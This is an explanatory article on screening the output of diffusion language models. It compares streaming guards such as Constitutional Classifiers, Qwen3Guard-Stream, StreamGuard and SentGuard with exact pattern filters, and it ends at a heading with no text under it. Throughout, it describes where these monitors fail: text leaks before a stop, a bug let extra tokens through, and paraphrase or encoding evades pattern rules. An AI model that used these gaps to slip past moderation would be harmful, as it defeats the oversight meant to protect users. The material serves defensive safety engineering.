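# Output moderation for language models that generate text by parallel denoising

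## How text is streamed, screened and denoised

Output moderation is the screening of text that a language model has generated. A guard, which is a separate classifier or filter, decides whether a service may show the text. Chat services run guards because a model's own training does not prevent every harmful answer. Engineers designed most guards for models that write a reply from first word to last. Diffusion language models instead refine a whole block of words in parallel over several passes, and any word in the block may change until the last pass. Only some of the usual checks work on such text.

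Both kinds of model handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, generates one token at a time and never changes a token it has written. It splits the probability of a reply of L tokens into a chain,

p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1}),

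and computes one factor per pass through the network. (The prompt conditions every factor too; the formula leaves it out.) The part of a reply from its first token up to some point is a prefix. Whatever an autoregressive model has written so far is always a prefix of the finished reply.

That property makes streaming simple. A streaming service sends each piece of the reply as soon as it exists. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* lists the events a developer should listen for: one that marks the start of the response, a series of "delta" events that carry successive pieces of text, and one that marks completion. The application adds each delta to the end of the text already on the screen. Streaming shortens the time to first text, the wait between sending a request and seeing the first words, but does not make the reply finish any sooner.

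### Three places to screen

A service can screen the prompt, the partial reply or the complete reply, and nothing stops it from doing all three.

Prompt screening happens before any reply exists, so a blocked request leaks nothing. But a prompt is only indirect evidence about the reply. For example, the sample request in OpenAI's moderation guide mentions a weapon but is harmless, because it asks the model to draft a brief refusal for someone who wants instructions for making one. Other prompts look innocent but lead to dangerous replies.

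A guard has the most information when it receives the complete reply. OpenAI's moderation model gives both the prompt and the reply an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen text categories, from harassment to instructions for self-harm. The scores still need interpretation, since a refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag. OpenAI tells developers to check the results before showing the output or acting on it. An application that streams cannot do this, because the scores arrive only after the full output, when the user has already read most of it.

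The compromise is to screen the partial reply as it streams. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that have run on streamed replies since the Claude 4 models. When a classifier detects a violation, the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal" and a category such as cyber. The text already sent, a truncated greeting in Anthropic's example, stays in the response. The request still counts as successful, so a developer who monitors only error rates will not notice these refusals. The developer also has to remove or rephrase the refused turn, or clear the conversation, or later requests in the same context will be refused too. OpenAI warns in its streaming guide that partial text is also harder to judge. For example, a chemistry lesson and a recipe for a poison can begin with the same sentences.

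This timing matters because nobody can recall text after release, the moment when a service sends it to a user or another program. The service can end the stream and the application can blank the screen, but the user may already have read or copied the text. A receiving program may already have acted on it, as when an agent runs a command before a late verdict arrives.

Cloud providers leave part of this choice to their customers. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which the guard holds back one or more chunks of the response and scans them before sending them on, which delays the text. AWS also offers an asynchronous mode. With Microsoft's asynchronous filter for its Azure OpenAI service, the text goes out immediately while the filter runs alongside. Microsoft acknowledges that the signal of a violation comes late, so harmful passages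 may already have been sent. It limits the feature to customers it has approved for modified filters.

If the model takes s seconds per token and the guard takes g seconds per decision (the guard delay), screening a complete reply of N tokens before sending it gives a time to first text of N·s + g. Holding back and screening chunks of m tokens reduces this to m·s + g. Asynchronous screening reduces it to s, but about g/s more tokens are sent before the guard's decision on any given token arrives. These estimates leave out network delay and the time to process the prompt.

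### Writing by denoising

Diffusion was used to generate images before it was applied to text. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, dates the first attempts with text to 2021. In training, a corruption process gradually destroys clean text, and a network learns to predict the original tokens from the corrupted ones. Generation runs in the opposite direction, from pure noise to text. The canvas is the block of positions that the model refines together. One pass of the network over the canvas is a denoising step, and the state of the canvas between two steps is a draft.

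At each denoising step, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. The decoder, which turns these probabilities into text, then accepts some tokens, usually those with the least uncertainty, and keeps them for the next draft. It tries again at the remaining positions in the next step.

Suppose a user asks when the last ferry leaves, and the model's final answer is "The last ferry leaves at midnight". If each word is one token, the canvas has six positions. The table shows an invented three-step run for each of the two common kinds of diffusion.

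| | Masked diffusion | Uniform diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | copper seven under violin Tuesday of |
| After step 1 | ▢ ▢ ferry ▢ at ▢ | lantern quickly ferry blue at dawn |
| After step 2 | The last ferry ▢ at ▢ | The last ferry pepper at dawn |
| After step 3 | The last ferry leaves at midnight | The last ferry leaves at midnight |

In masked diffusion, a position is blank until the decoder fills it. In the example, the model fills in "ferry" and "at" before the sentence's opening words. Those two words make "The last" likely, and the model then fills the remaining gaps. In the basic method, a filled position doesn't change, although some decoders revise filled positions.

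In uniform diffusion every position holds some token at all times. The canvas starts as six random words. After step 1 the decoder has accepted "ferry", "at" and "dawn", and the other three positions hold fresh random words. "Dawn" is a reasonable guess at that point, but once "last" is on the canvas the network rates "midnight" higher, and at step 3 the decoder replaces "dawn" with "midnight". A plain masked model that had filled in "dawn" at step 1 could not change it later.

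Uniform and masked diffusion differ in how they corrupt text during training. In the formulas below, κ falls from 1 for clean text to 0 for pure noise, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The version of uniform diffusion in Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) keeps each token with probability κ and otherwise replaces it with one drawn at random from the vocabulary. A position therefore still holds its original token with probability κ + (1 − κ)/V, because the random draw can return the same token. Masked diffusion also keeps each token with probability κ, but replaces it with the blank marker with probability 1 − κ.

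A masked draft shows which positions are still open, but in a uniform draft nothing in the text distinguishes "ferry", which the decoder chose, from "pepper", which is noise. A simple word filter applied to uniform drafts would therefore flag noise. DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and a canvas of 256, so a filter with 1,000 forbidden single-token words would find on average about one match (256 × 1,000 / 262,000) in a canvas of pure noise.

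Accepted tokens can mislead too, because the decoder chooses each new token based on the previous draft, without taking into account its other choices in the same step. If the model in the example had filled the second and sixth positions together, it could have paired "first" with "midnight". The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* acknowledges that this independence occasionally produces local inconsistencies. In the extreme case, Dieleman notes, a discrete model that generated all its tokens in one step could not capture any relation between them. Using several steps gives the model a chance to repair such mismatches, so an early draft may well contain phrases that do not appear in the final text.

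Continuous denoising models, which Dieleman describes as resurgent in 2026, add noise to the numerical vectors that stand for tokens. Most of them convert the result back into tokens only at the end, so a text classifier would have no text to check before then unless the service also converted the intermediate drafts.

### Why long replies come in blocks

DiffusionGemma writes a reply block by block because its canvas has a fixed length and replies vary. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and denoises it with the prompt as context. When that canvas is finished, the model commits it, which means that its tokens can no longer change. The model then starts the next canvas from fresh noise, with the prompt and all the committed text as context, and repeats the process until it generates a token that marks the end of its turn. A reply of 700 tokens would take two full canvases and 188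 tokens of a third.

Block-by-block generation also saves computation. The model encodes each committed canvas once and stores the result for later canvases, so it never has to process the whole history again. With a single canvas long enough for any reply, the network would have to process every position at every denoising step, including those a short answer leaves empty. However, mistakes in a committed canvas stay there. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* calls the scheme block-autoregressive because generation is parallel within a canvas and left to right from one canvas to the next.

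What reaches the user depends on the interface. Inception's *Streaming & Diffusion*, the developer guide for a commercial diffusion model called Mercury 3, describes two modes. Ordinary streaming sends chunks of refined text. A "diffusing" mode sends each intermediate draft as the full text in its current state, and the sample code overwrites the display each time. Each overwritten draft has still left the server, so it counts as a release, and a guard that checks only the final answer misses all the earlier drafts the user saw.

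Mercury 3 and DiffusionGemma are the most prominent diffusion language models in late 2026. Google announced DiffusionGemma on 10 June (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*). It uses uniform diffusion, and anyone can download its weights, though Google still recommends its autoregressive Gemma 4 models where quality matters most, as The Decoder reported in *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*. Inception introduced Mercury 3 on 19 October in *Diffusion at Scale* and sells access to it and to a variant for voice applications. The benchmark results for Mercury 3 come from Inception, and Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, noted a day after the launch that no outside group had yet published a test. Other often-mentioned models are LLaDA, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, Seed Diffusion and Google's earlier demonstration model, Gemini Diffusion.

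### What a left-to-right guard takes for granted

A guard for streamed autoregressive text relies on three assumptions. They hold so reliably for autoregressive models that designers rarely have to state them.

1. The text so far is a prefix of the final reply. The guard can therefore learn from truncated replies and, as each token arrives, build on its earlier computation instead of starting over. A draft on a canvas breaks this assumption, because it may contain the end of a sentence before the beginning, with blanks or random tokens in between.

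2. The tokens are final. If the guard has cleared a passage, the user will get exactly that passage. Until a diffusion model commits its canvas, a later denoising step may turn a harmless draft into a harmful one or the reverse, which leaves the earlier verdict out of date.

3. Tokens arrive one at a time, with time between them. The guard does its work in those gaps and can stop the stream at the first bad token. A diffusion model finishes a whole canvas at one moment, so the guard must either classify hundreds of tokens together or keep the user waiting while it works through them.

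## Constitutional Classifiers and Qwen3Guard-Stream: screening every token

The most fine-grained way to check streamed text is to score each token as the chat model generates it. Guards that do this are usually language models that process text from left to right, so their internal state after each token depends on that token and everything before it. A small output layer, called a head, turns this state into a harm score. The guard reuses its computation for earlier tokens, so it only has to process the newest one.

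*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares its per-token guard with an ordinary guard that has to reread the whole reply after every 32 new tokens. For a 1,024-token reply, the ordinary guard would process 16,896 tokens over 32 readings, while the per-token guard would process 1,024.

A guard that screens every token is harder to train than one that screens complete replies. A person can label a complete reply as harmful, but it is unclear how to label its first few tokens, which may be as innocent as "Here is a short overview of". The guards in this section differ mainly in how their designers chose to label partial replies.

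### Giving every prefix the final label

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generates training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier screens the prompt, and a second, the output classifier, screens the reply as it streams, without access to the prompt.

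Each training reply has a single label y, which is 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. After every token t, the output classifier estimates the probability p_t that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful. Training minimises

loss = λ · (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over all tokens t = 1 … T.

The binary cross-entropy (BCE) is small when p_t is close to y and grows steeply as p_t approaches the wrong answer. The next-token loss preserves the model's general ability to predict text, and λ sets its weight. In a harmful reply of 400 tokens, the BCE term penalises the classifier for not predicting harm even at token 1. The rest of the reply is not available at that point, so the best the classifier can learn is how often replies that begin this way turn out to be harmful.

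In use, the service stops the stream as soon as the score for any token exceeds a threshold. It can't undo a stop, so what matters for the reply as a whole is the highest score so far. The training accounts for this by moving gradually from the score of each token to the running maximum:

p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s₁, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the head's own output at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Sharma and colleagues phased in the maximum because using it from the start would give a correction only to the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

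A strict threshold stops more attacks but also more innocent replies. The first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none of their 113 reports showed it answering all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. For a later version, the team added more examples of harmless content and reset the thresholds. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations.

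Sharma and colleagues estimated the extra computation at 23.7% from Anthropic's prices per token. They assumed that the output classifier reads each finished reply once, so the figure does not measure the computation needed to screen a reply as it streams. Most of the extra computation comes from screening prompts, because the input in their sample averaged 19,323 tokens and the reply 607. Both classifiers are versions of the same model, so the output classifier, which processes about 3% of the tokens, accounts for roughly 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points, and delay is a bigger problem than compute when screening replies.

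### Whether the stream stops in time

The automated tests used complete replies, but a user reading a streamed reply sees everything generated before the classifier stops it. To measure how often this partial text is harmful, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.70%. When the output classifier caught an attempt that the prompt classifier had let through, they cut the reply at the first token that scored above the threshold. A language model then compared each fragment with the answer of a model without safety training and judged 117 fragments harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

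That percentage understates the rate among replies that the output classifier had to stop, because the 10,000 attempts include those that the prompt classifier blocked before any reply existed. The test also assumes that the stream ends exactly at the flagged token. In the trial with outside testers, an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag, and one report looked like a complete break of the system until the team found the cause. Those 128 tokens are half of one DiffusionGemma canvas. A service can avoid such leaks by holding text back, as a guard called SentGuard does.

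### The 2026 successor

Anthropic has since replaced this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an exchange classifier, a guard that judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. The 2025 output classifier examined replies in isolation, so it could miss harm that only the conversation reveals.

Running a full exchange classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the new system works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute because it reuses these numbers. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate classifier examines it, and the final decision combines both scores. In the experiments, the probe used activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, with a window of 16 tokens. United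 Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, a secondary account, reports that about 5.5% of exchanges reach the second stage and that the final decision weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

Anthropic reports in *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the new system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. It refuses 0.05% of production traffic, and testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* also claims a 40-fold reduction in compute, measured against Anthropic's own single-stage exchange classifier rather than the 2025 system. All these figures come from Anthropic, which has not released the classifiers for others to test.

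### Marking the token where harm begins

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a guard from the Qwen team at Alibaba, with freely available weights in three sizes (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters). To label replies, the team looked for the token at which each one becomes harmful, instead of giving the whole reply one label.

Two tests were used to find that token. In the first, several language models continued each prefix of a harmful reply, and a guard model for complete text classified the results. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the last token of the prefix was flagged. This test alone would flag too many tokens, because some models produce harmful continuations of innocent text. So in the second test, a large language model judged each prefix as it stood, without guessing what might follow. The first token that both tests flagged became the boundary. Tokens before it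 were labeled safe, and the boundary token and all later ones received the label of the whole reply.

These labels are safe, unsafe and controversial. The third covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on a service's own rules. To find examples, the team trained a stricter and a looser model and labeled texts controversial when the two models disagreed. A service can run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

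Qwen3Guard-Stream has two heads, one for the prompt and one for the reply. Each head outputs a label and a harm category, such as violence or personal data. They work in this order:

1. The service sends the prompt to the chat model and the guard at the same time.
2. The prompt head classifies the complete prompt, and the service decides whether to continue.
3. The chat model generates a token, and the service forwards it to the guard.
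4. The response head classifies the token. If this token and the one before it are both unsafe or controversial, the guard flags the reply. Otherwise the loop returns to step 3.

The two-token rule keeps a single stray score from ending a harmless reply.

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful replies that the guard flags) on a scale of 0 to 100. Judging from partial text lowered the score by about two or three points. On English replies, the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard averaged 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads complete replies. The gap was 2.1 points on Chinese replies and 1.8 on a multilingual set. Both averages are somewhat inflated because the team used the better of the strict and loose mode scores on each benchmark.

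To measure delay, human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 replies. In nearly 86% of them, the first token the guard flagged was in that sentence. The guard had more difficulty with 569 replies that included the model's reasoning before the answer, detecting the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the informal, unstructured style of reasoning text. They also warn that the guard may be less reliable on ambiguous phrases early in a reply, when it has little context.

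The timing test is easier than it looks. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, who built a rival guard, point out that the marked sentence is the first sentence of the reply in 91% of the 813 cases. The test therefore provides little evidence about replies that start harmlessly and turn harmful later, where a per-token guard would be most useful.

When the guard flags a reply, a service can revise it instead of ending it. Zhao and colleagues connected Qwen3Guard-Stream to CARE, a method that holds back a buffer of 40 tokens, deletes recent text when the guard flags it and has the chat model try again. On harmful prompts, this raised the share of safe replies from a small Qwen model from 47.5% to 85.7%. It also added an average wait of 70 tokens. Even a left-to-right model can therefore revise its text, as long as the service has not released it yet.

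### Learning from incomplete text

A simpler alternative is to train a guard on complete replies and apply it to unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference* by running ordinary classifiers trained this way on each growing prefix. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies, fell by 7 to 14 points, depending on the size of the underlying Qwen model. The largest model's score fell from 92.75 to 78.60, mainly because it wrongly flagged about 37% of harmless replies.

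The Streaming Content Monitor is a guard trained on FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs with a label on every token. The labelling method is crude: a language model labels each sentence, and then the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences count as harmful, while words such as "of" and "the" count as harmless. The researchers chose this rule after two more sophisticated methods gave poor labels, and they acknowledge that it misses harm that depends on context or implication.

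During training, a token scorer rates each token, and a second scorer rates the complete reply from the state after the last token. An extra loss term links the two:

logic loss = −log(1 − c_reply + c_reply · c_max)

where c_reply is the score of the complete reply and c_max is the highest token score. Suppose the reply scorer gives 0.9. If no token scores above 0.1, the loss is about 1.66; if one token reaches 0.9, it is only 0.09. The token scorer thus learns to flag something in every reply that ends up harmful. Li and colleagues discard the reply scorer after training, and the token scorer works alone on the stream.

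The monitor stops the reply once it has flagged k tokens, which need not be adjacent. As k increased from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. A service for children might use a low k, and a customer helpdesk might use a higher one.

With k chosen on separate validation data, the three sizes of the monitor reached macro F1 scores between 95.6 and 97.9, close to or above those of classifiers that read complete replies. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a harmful reply. But much of this performance may come from the prompt, which the monitor also reads. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful replies in FineHarm came from harmless prompts, and a rule that flagged every reply to a harmful prompt would be right for 78.5% of the dataset. The test replies also come from the same dataset as the training replies, so the scores do not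 show how the monitor would handle new kinds of harm.

### Forecasting what comes next

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, object to both ways of labelling a prefix. The final label marks harmless openings such as "The" as harmful whenever the reply later goes wrong. A boundary label has the opposite problem: a prefix that is clearly leading up to dangerous instructions still counts as safe until the instructions begin. Their guard, StreamGuard, learns to predict the average harm of the replies that could follow from a given prefix:

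V(prompt, prefix) = average over likely continuations of harm(prompt, prefix + continuation)

The team could not average harm scores over all possible continuations of a prefix, so they sampled 16, four from each of four language models. They scored each completed reply from 0 to 1 with a guard for complete text and used the average as the training target. If 12 of the 16 were fully harmful and the others harmless, the target would be 0.75.

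This is similar to Anthropic's method, because a classifier trained on final labels also learns an average over replies that start the same way, only some of which turn out harmful. But after the first few tokens almost every prefix is unique, so the training data has only one outcome for each. Sixteen samples give a less noisy estimate of the risk.

Anthropic's classifiers are not public, so Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was trained on boundary labels. Both guards in the table have 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3Guard-Stream runs in strict mode. The timing figures use the same 813 harmful replies. "On time" means the guard flagged the reply by the end of the first harmful sentence.

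| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | StreamGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on six sets of replies | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| Flagged on time | 89.9% | 92.6% |
| Flagged late | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Never flagged | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| False alarms on harmless replies with suspicious wording | 4.6% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard missed about 24 fewer replies out of 813 than Qwen3Guard-Stream, without raising more false alarms. The gain is modest, and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored higher on the HarmBench benchmark (85.0 against 83.3). StreamGuard also relied on a guard from the Qwen3Guard family to score the sampled continuations.

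The forecast depends on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of the replies on time with samples from Llama 3 8B alone, but only 85.9% with samples from Qwen2.5 7B alone. Taking the highest of the 16 scores instead of their average raised the on-time rate to 95.1%, but also raised false alarms to 6.8%. Versions with a label only at every fourth or eighth token after the opening did about as well as the main version.

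### What these guards need from the text

The guards all rely on the three assumptions at the end of the previous section, but each in its own way.

| Guard | The text so far is a prefix | Tokens are final | Tokens arrive one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | Training scores every left-to-right prefix | The highest score so far stands, even if the text behind it changes | The stream ends at the flagged token |
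| Qwen3Guard-Stream | The boundary label comes from continuing a prefix | The two-token rule compares neighbouring tokens and never returns to them | The guard labels each token before the next one arrives |
| Streaming Content Monitor | Each score depends on the prompt and all earlier tokens | The count of flagged tokens never goes down | The stream ends at the k-th flagged token |
| StreamGuard | The score forecasts text that does not exist yet | The service acts on the forecast at once | The decision has to fit between two tokens |

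A draft on a canvas violates the first two assumptions. If an early draft contains a harmful phrase that the diffusion model replaces two steps later, the running maximum in Constitutional Classifiers would still hold the high score for that phrase, and the Streaming Content Monitor would still count its tokens, unless the service reset the guard at every step. StreamGuard has a different problem because its score forecasts the text to the right of a prefix, and a draft may already contain some of that text.

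The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* also depends on the model it monitors, because it was trained on the activations of one autoregressive model. A diffusion model computes new activations for every position at each denoising step, so engineers would have to train a new probe and decide which steps to run it on.

Once the model commits a canvas, the first two assumptions hold again and only the timing differs. Kavumba and colleagues measured between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision across the guards they tested. The slowest took 97% of the time that Llama 3 8B needs to generate one token. A guard that scored the 256 tokens of a finished DiffusionGemma canvas one after another at those speeds, rather than in a single pass, would make the user wait between 0.6 and 2.4 seconds for each canvas.

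## SentGuard and exact pattern filters: holding text back until it is checked

A service can stop a stream when a per-token guard flags it, but the flagged text may already be on the user's screen. To prevent that, the guard must approve each piece of the reply before the service sends it, a rule called check-before-release here. A diffusion model that finishes its text in blocks needs the same rule, and two systems from 2026 show how it works on ordinary streams.

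Some common software sends text to the user before checking it by default. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* documents the settings of NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to chat applications. With the default settings, the user receives each chunk of 200 tokens before the guard runs on it. If the guard flags a chunk, the stream ends with an error message, but the user already has that chunk. A developer can reverse the order with one setting, but the user must then wait for the guard on every chunk. AWS checks first by default. Its asynchronous mode, which sends text before checking it, does not support masking sensitive information, which makes sense because the user may already have read it.

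### SentGuard: checking one sentence while the model writes the next

Pausing the model while the guard checks each chunk would slow the reply. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the model keep writing into a hidden buffer during the check. Each time the model completes a sentence, the guard checks the reply up to that point, and the service shows the sentence only after the guard approves it.

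Suppose a model writes 40 tokens per second in sentences of 10 tokens, and a guard needs 36 ms per check. The model finishes the first sentence at 250 ms and the user sees it at 286 ms. The second is ready at 500 ms and visible at 536 ms. The display stays 36 ms behind the model, however long the reply is.

The "sentences" are often only clauses, because the software cuts the text at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, including those in abbreviations, decimal numbers, web addresses and code. The average reply in the delay test has 160 tokens in 16 pieces, or about 10 tokens per piece.

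The guard is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives the user's question and the reply so far, with an instruction to classify only the reply. It outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", followed by a short record of its evidence. Because the verdict comes first, the service can act before the guard has finished generating its output. The streaming tests counted "uncertain" as unsafe.

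Training has two stages. In the first, the guard learns to judge complete replies. The second adds replies cut off at the end of a sentence and minimises

loss = (loss on complete replies) + 4 · (loss on cut-off replies).

The training data come from StreamSafe, a set of about 61,500 complete and partial conversations in eight harm categories. Some contain replies that language models gave to simulated harmful questions, and the rest come from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. For each harmful reply, an annotation marks the earliest sentence with evidence of harm. Up to two partial versions of the reply that end before that sentence are labelled safe. Up to three that end at or after it are labelled unsafe, as is the complete reply. Each harmless reply provides one early partial version and its full text, both labelled safe. This is the boundary labelling of Qwen3Guard-Stream, applied to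 sentences instead of tokens.

On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, a guard trained only on complete replies flagged 61.3% of harmful replies within the first two pieces. Adding cut-off replies in the second stage raised this to 88.7%.

The next table compares SentGuard with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on the four benchmarks that Yu and colleagues did not build. A false alarm is a harmless reply that the guard flagged at any point.

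| Benchmark | SentGuard: harmful replies flagged within two pieces | Qwen3Guard-Stream: the same | SentGuard: false alarms | Qwen3Guard-Stream: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Averaged over these four and StreamSafe, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of harmful replies within two pieces and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. This measure is somewhat lenient because it counts any flag in the first two pieces as a success, whether or not the harm has started by then. The harmful replies in WildGuardTest are long, with early stopping saving about 450 tokens per reply, while two pieces amount to about 20 tokens. A guard that flags a reply so early probably relies heavily on the question, despite the instruction to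 judge only the reply.

On complete replies, SentGuard performs about as well as the Qwen3Guard version for complete text, which is a good result for a model half the size. SentGuard has the highest average F1 score in the comparison, 88.7 against Qwen3Guard's 88.5, but its lead comes from StreamSafe, its own dataset. On the four outside benchmarks, SentGuard averages 86.2 and Qwen3Guard averages 86.8.

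### When the guard cannot keep up

With M pieces of m tokens each, s seconds per token and a guard delay of g, the checks add

extra time = (M − 1) · max(0, g − m·s) + g

to the time the model needs to write the reply. If the model takes longer to write a piece than the guard takes to check one, the middle term is zero and only the last check costs anything. For the average reply, that is 36 ms. Stopping the model for each of the 16 checks would add 576 ms.

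The guard can keep up with the model at speeds up to about 278 tokens per second (10 tokens in 36 ms). At 320 tokens per second, the model finishes a piece in about 31 ms and the guard falls behind by almost 5 ms each time. Yu and colleagues put the total delay for that speed at 102.5 ms, close to the 107 ms the formula gives. This delay matters for diffusion models because their main attraction is speed.

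These figures come from replayed replies and use the same average guard time for every check. They leave out the time checks would spend queuing on a busy server.

Holding text back helps only if the guard detects the harm before the text reaches the user. If it approves a harmful third sentence and flags harm only at the fifth, the user already has the third and fourth. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the buffer does not eliminate all exposure.

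### An exact filter for fixed patterns

SentGuard estimates whether text is harmful, but rules made of fixed text patterns need no estimate, because a program can determine with certainty whether a pattern occurs. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes such a filter, which Frost's company, HEOSSI, uses in its AI system Bee. Each rule combines two patterns, and a reply breaks the rule only if it contains both, in either order. This reduces the number of harmless replies blocked for a single suspicious term.

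The filter works as follows:

1. The model delivers a chunk, and the filter adds it to the text so far.
2. The filter scans the whole text for every pair of patterns.
3. If no pair is complete, the service sends the chunk.
4. If a pair is complete, the filter withholds this chunk and everything after it, and the service shows a refusal or ends the reply.

The user never receives the chunk that completes a pair, but may well have received the first pattern and all the text around it. In 32 small tests, the filter had released a median of 48 characters when it stopped the reply. The guarantee fails if the application sends a chunk before the filter has checked it, or processes chunks out of order.

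To avoid scanning all the text each time, Frost tested versions that scan less, using 128 texts that each contained one complete pair. The full scan caught all 128. A version that kept only the last 512 characters besides the new chunk caught 96, and one that scanned each chunk alone caught 38. The 512-character version missed 32 texts, which equals the number in which 1,024 characters separated the two patterns. NeMo Guardrails has a similar limit. By default, each check covers a chunk of 200 tokens plus the 50 tokens before it, so it cannot connect two words that are 300 tokens apart.

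However, the full scan becomes slow when the chunks are small. For a 16,384-character reply, it took 13.3 ms with 512-character chunks and 829.6 ms with 8-character chunks. The smaller chunks require 2,048 scans instead of 32, which process about 62 times as many characters in total.

### Provisional and stable matches

The obvious remedy is to store the matches already found and check only the new text. The paper's first version left this to future work, and a revised version implements it. This is difficult because a match at the end of the text may disappear when more text arrives.

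Frost's example is "color", which may turn into "colors". Suppose a rule pairs the whole word "color" with the whole word "printer" (the second word and the sentences below are invented). Two replies start with the same chunk:

| Chunk | Reply A so far | "color" in A | Reply B so far | "color" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The color | provisional match | The color | provisional match |
| 2 | The colors of the | no match | The color of the | stable match |
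| 3 | The colors of the printer | no match, so the chunk goes out | The color of the printer | stable match, so the filter withholds the chunk |

A match is provisional if it holds for the text so far but later text could undo it. It is stable if it will hold whatever comes next. In reply B, the space after "color" makes the match stable, so the filter can store it permanently. In reply A, the letter "s" undoes the match. A filter that had permanently stored "color" after the first chunk would wrongly block reply A when "printer" arrived.

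The filter counts provisional matches in the current decision, but tests them again when the next chunk arrives. In the third chunk of reply B, "printer" is at the end of the text and therefore provisional. If the filter waited for the next character before counting it, it would already have sent the chunk that completes the pair.

Frost proves in his equivalence theorem that the filter with stored matches reaches the same decision after every chunk as a full scan of all the text so far. Both therefore release the same chunks and stop at the same one. The proof relies on new text always arriving at the end. New text can't undo a stable match, so storing one is safe. It can undo a provisional match, but the filter tests those again. Any match that did not exist before must involve the end of the old text or the new chunk.

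The theorem compares the filter with a scan of the text so far, and a scan of the finished reply may give a different result. If the chunk after "printer" had been "s", the finished reply would not have broken the rule, but the filter would already have stopped it.

Frost also compared the two methods on 101,653 test cases and found no mismatch. For a reply of 16,384 characters, the filter with stored matches took 30.2 ms and the full scan took 96.6 ms. With chunks of 512 characters, the full scan was faster because it had to run only 32 times. All these results come from the developer of a commercial product, and nobody has independently reproduced them.

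### Exact enforcement of a narrow policy

The theorem guarantees that the filter applies its patterns correctly, but the patterns may still miss most harmful text. Frost's four rules caught none of 394 replies from Aegis 2.0 that a jury of language models had labelled unsafe. Paraphrasing the text or encoding it differently is enough to evade the filter.

For comparison, he ran Llama Guard 3 1B, a small learned guard from Meta, on the same replies. It caught 202 of the 394, or about 51%, but also flagged 28 of 338 safe replies, while the pattern filter flagged none of the 338. Llama Guard took about 150 ms per reply.

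The patterns also cannot distinguish harmful intent from defensive intent. The filter flagged four of the 13,114 training answers for Bee, and all four were defensive cybersecurity material, such as advice on writing detection rules for malware, which naturally contains both halves of a suspicious pair. Frost was the only reviewer of these cases.

He therefore recommends the filter as a backstop behind a learned guard. The filter cannot replace a guard like SentGuard, but it is a reasonable addition when a company has a short list of strings that must never appear together and needs to be able to show that the rule works.

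### What happens when earlier text changes

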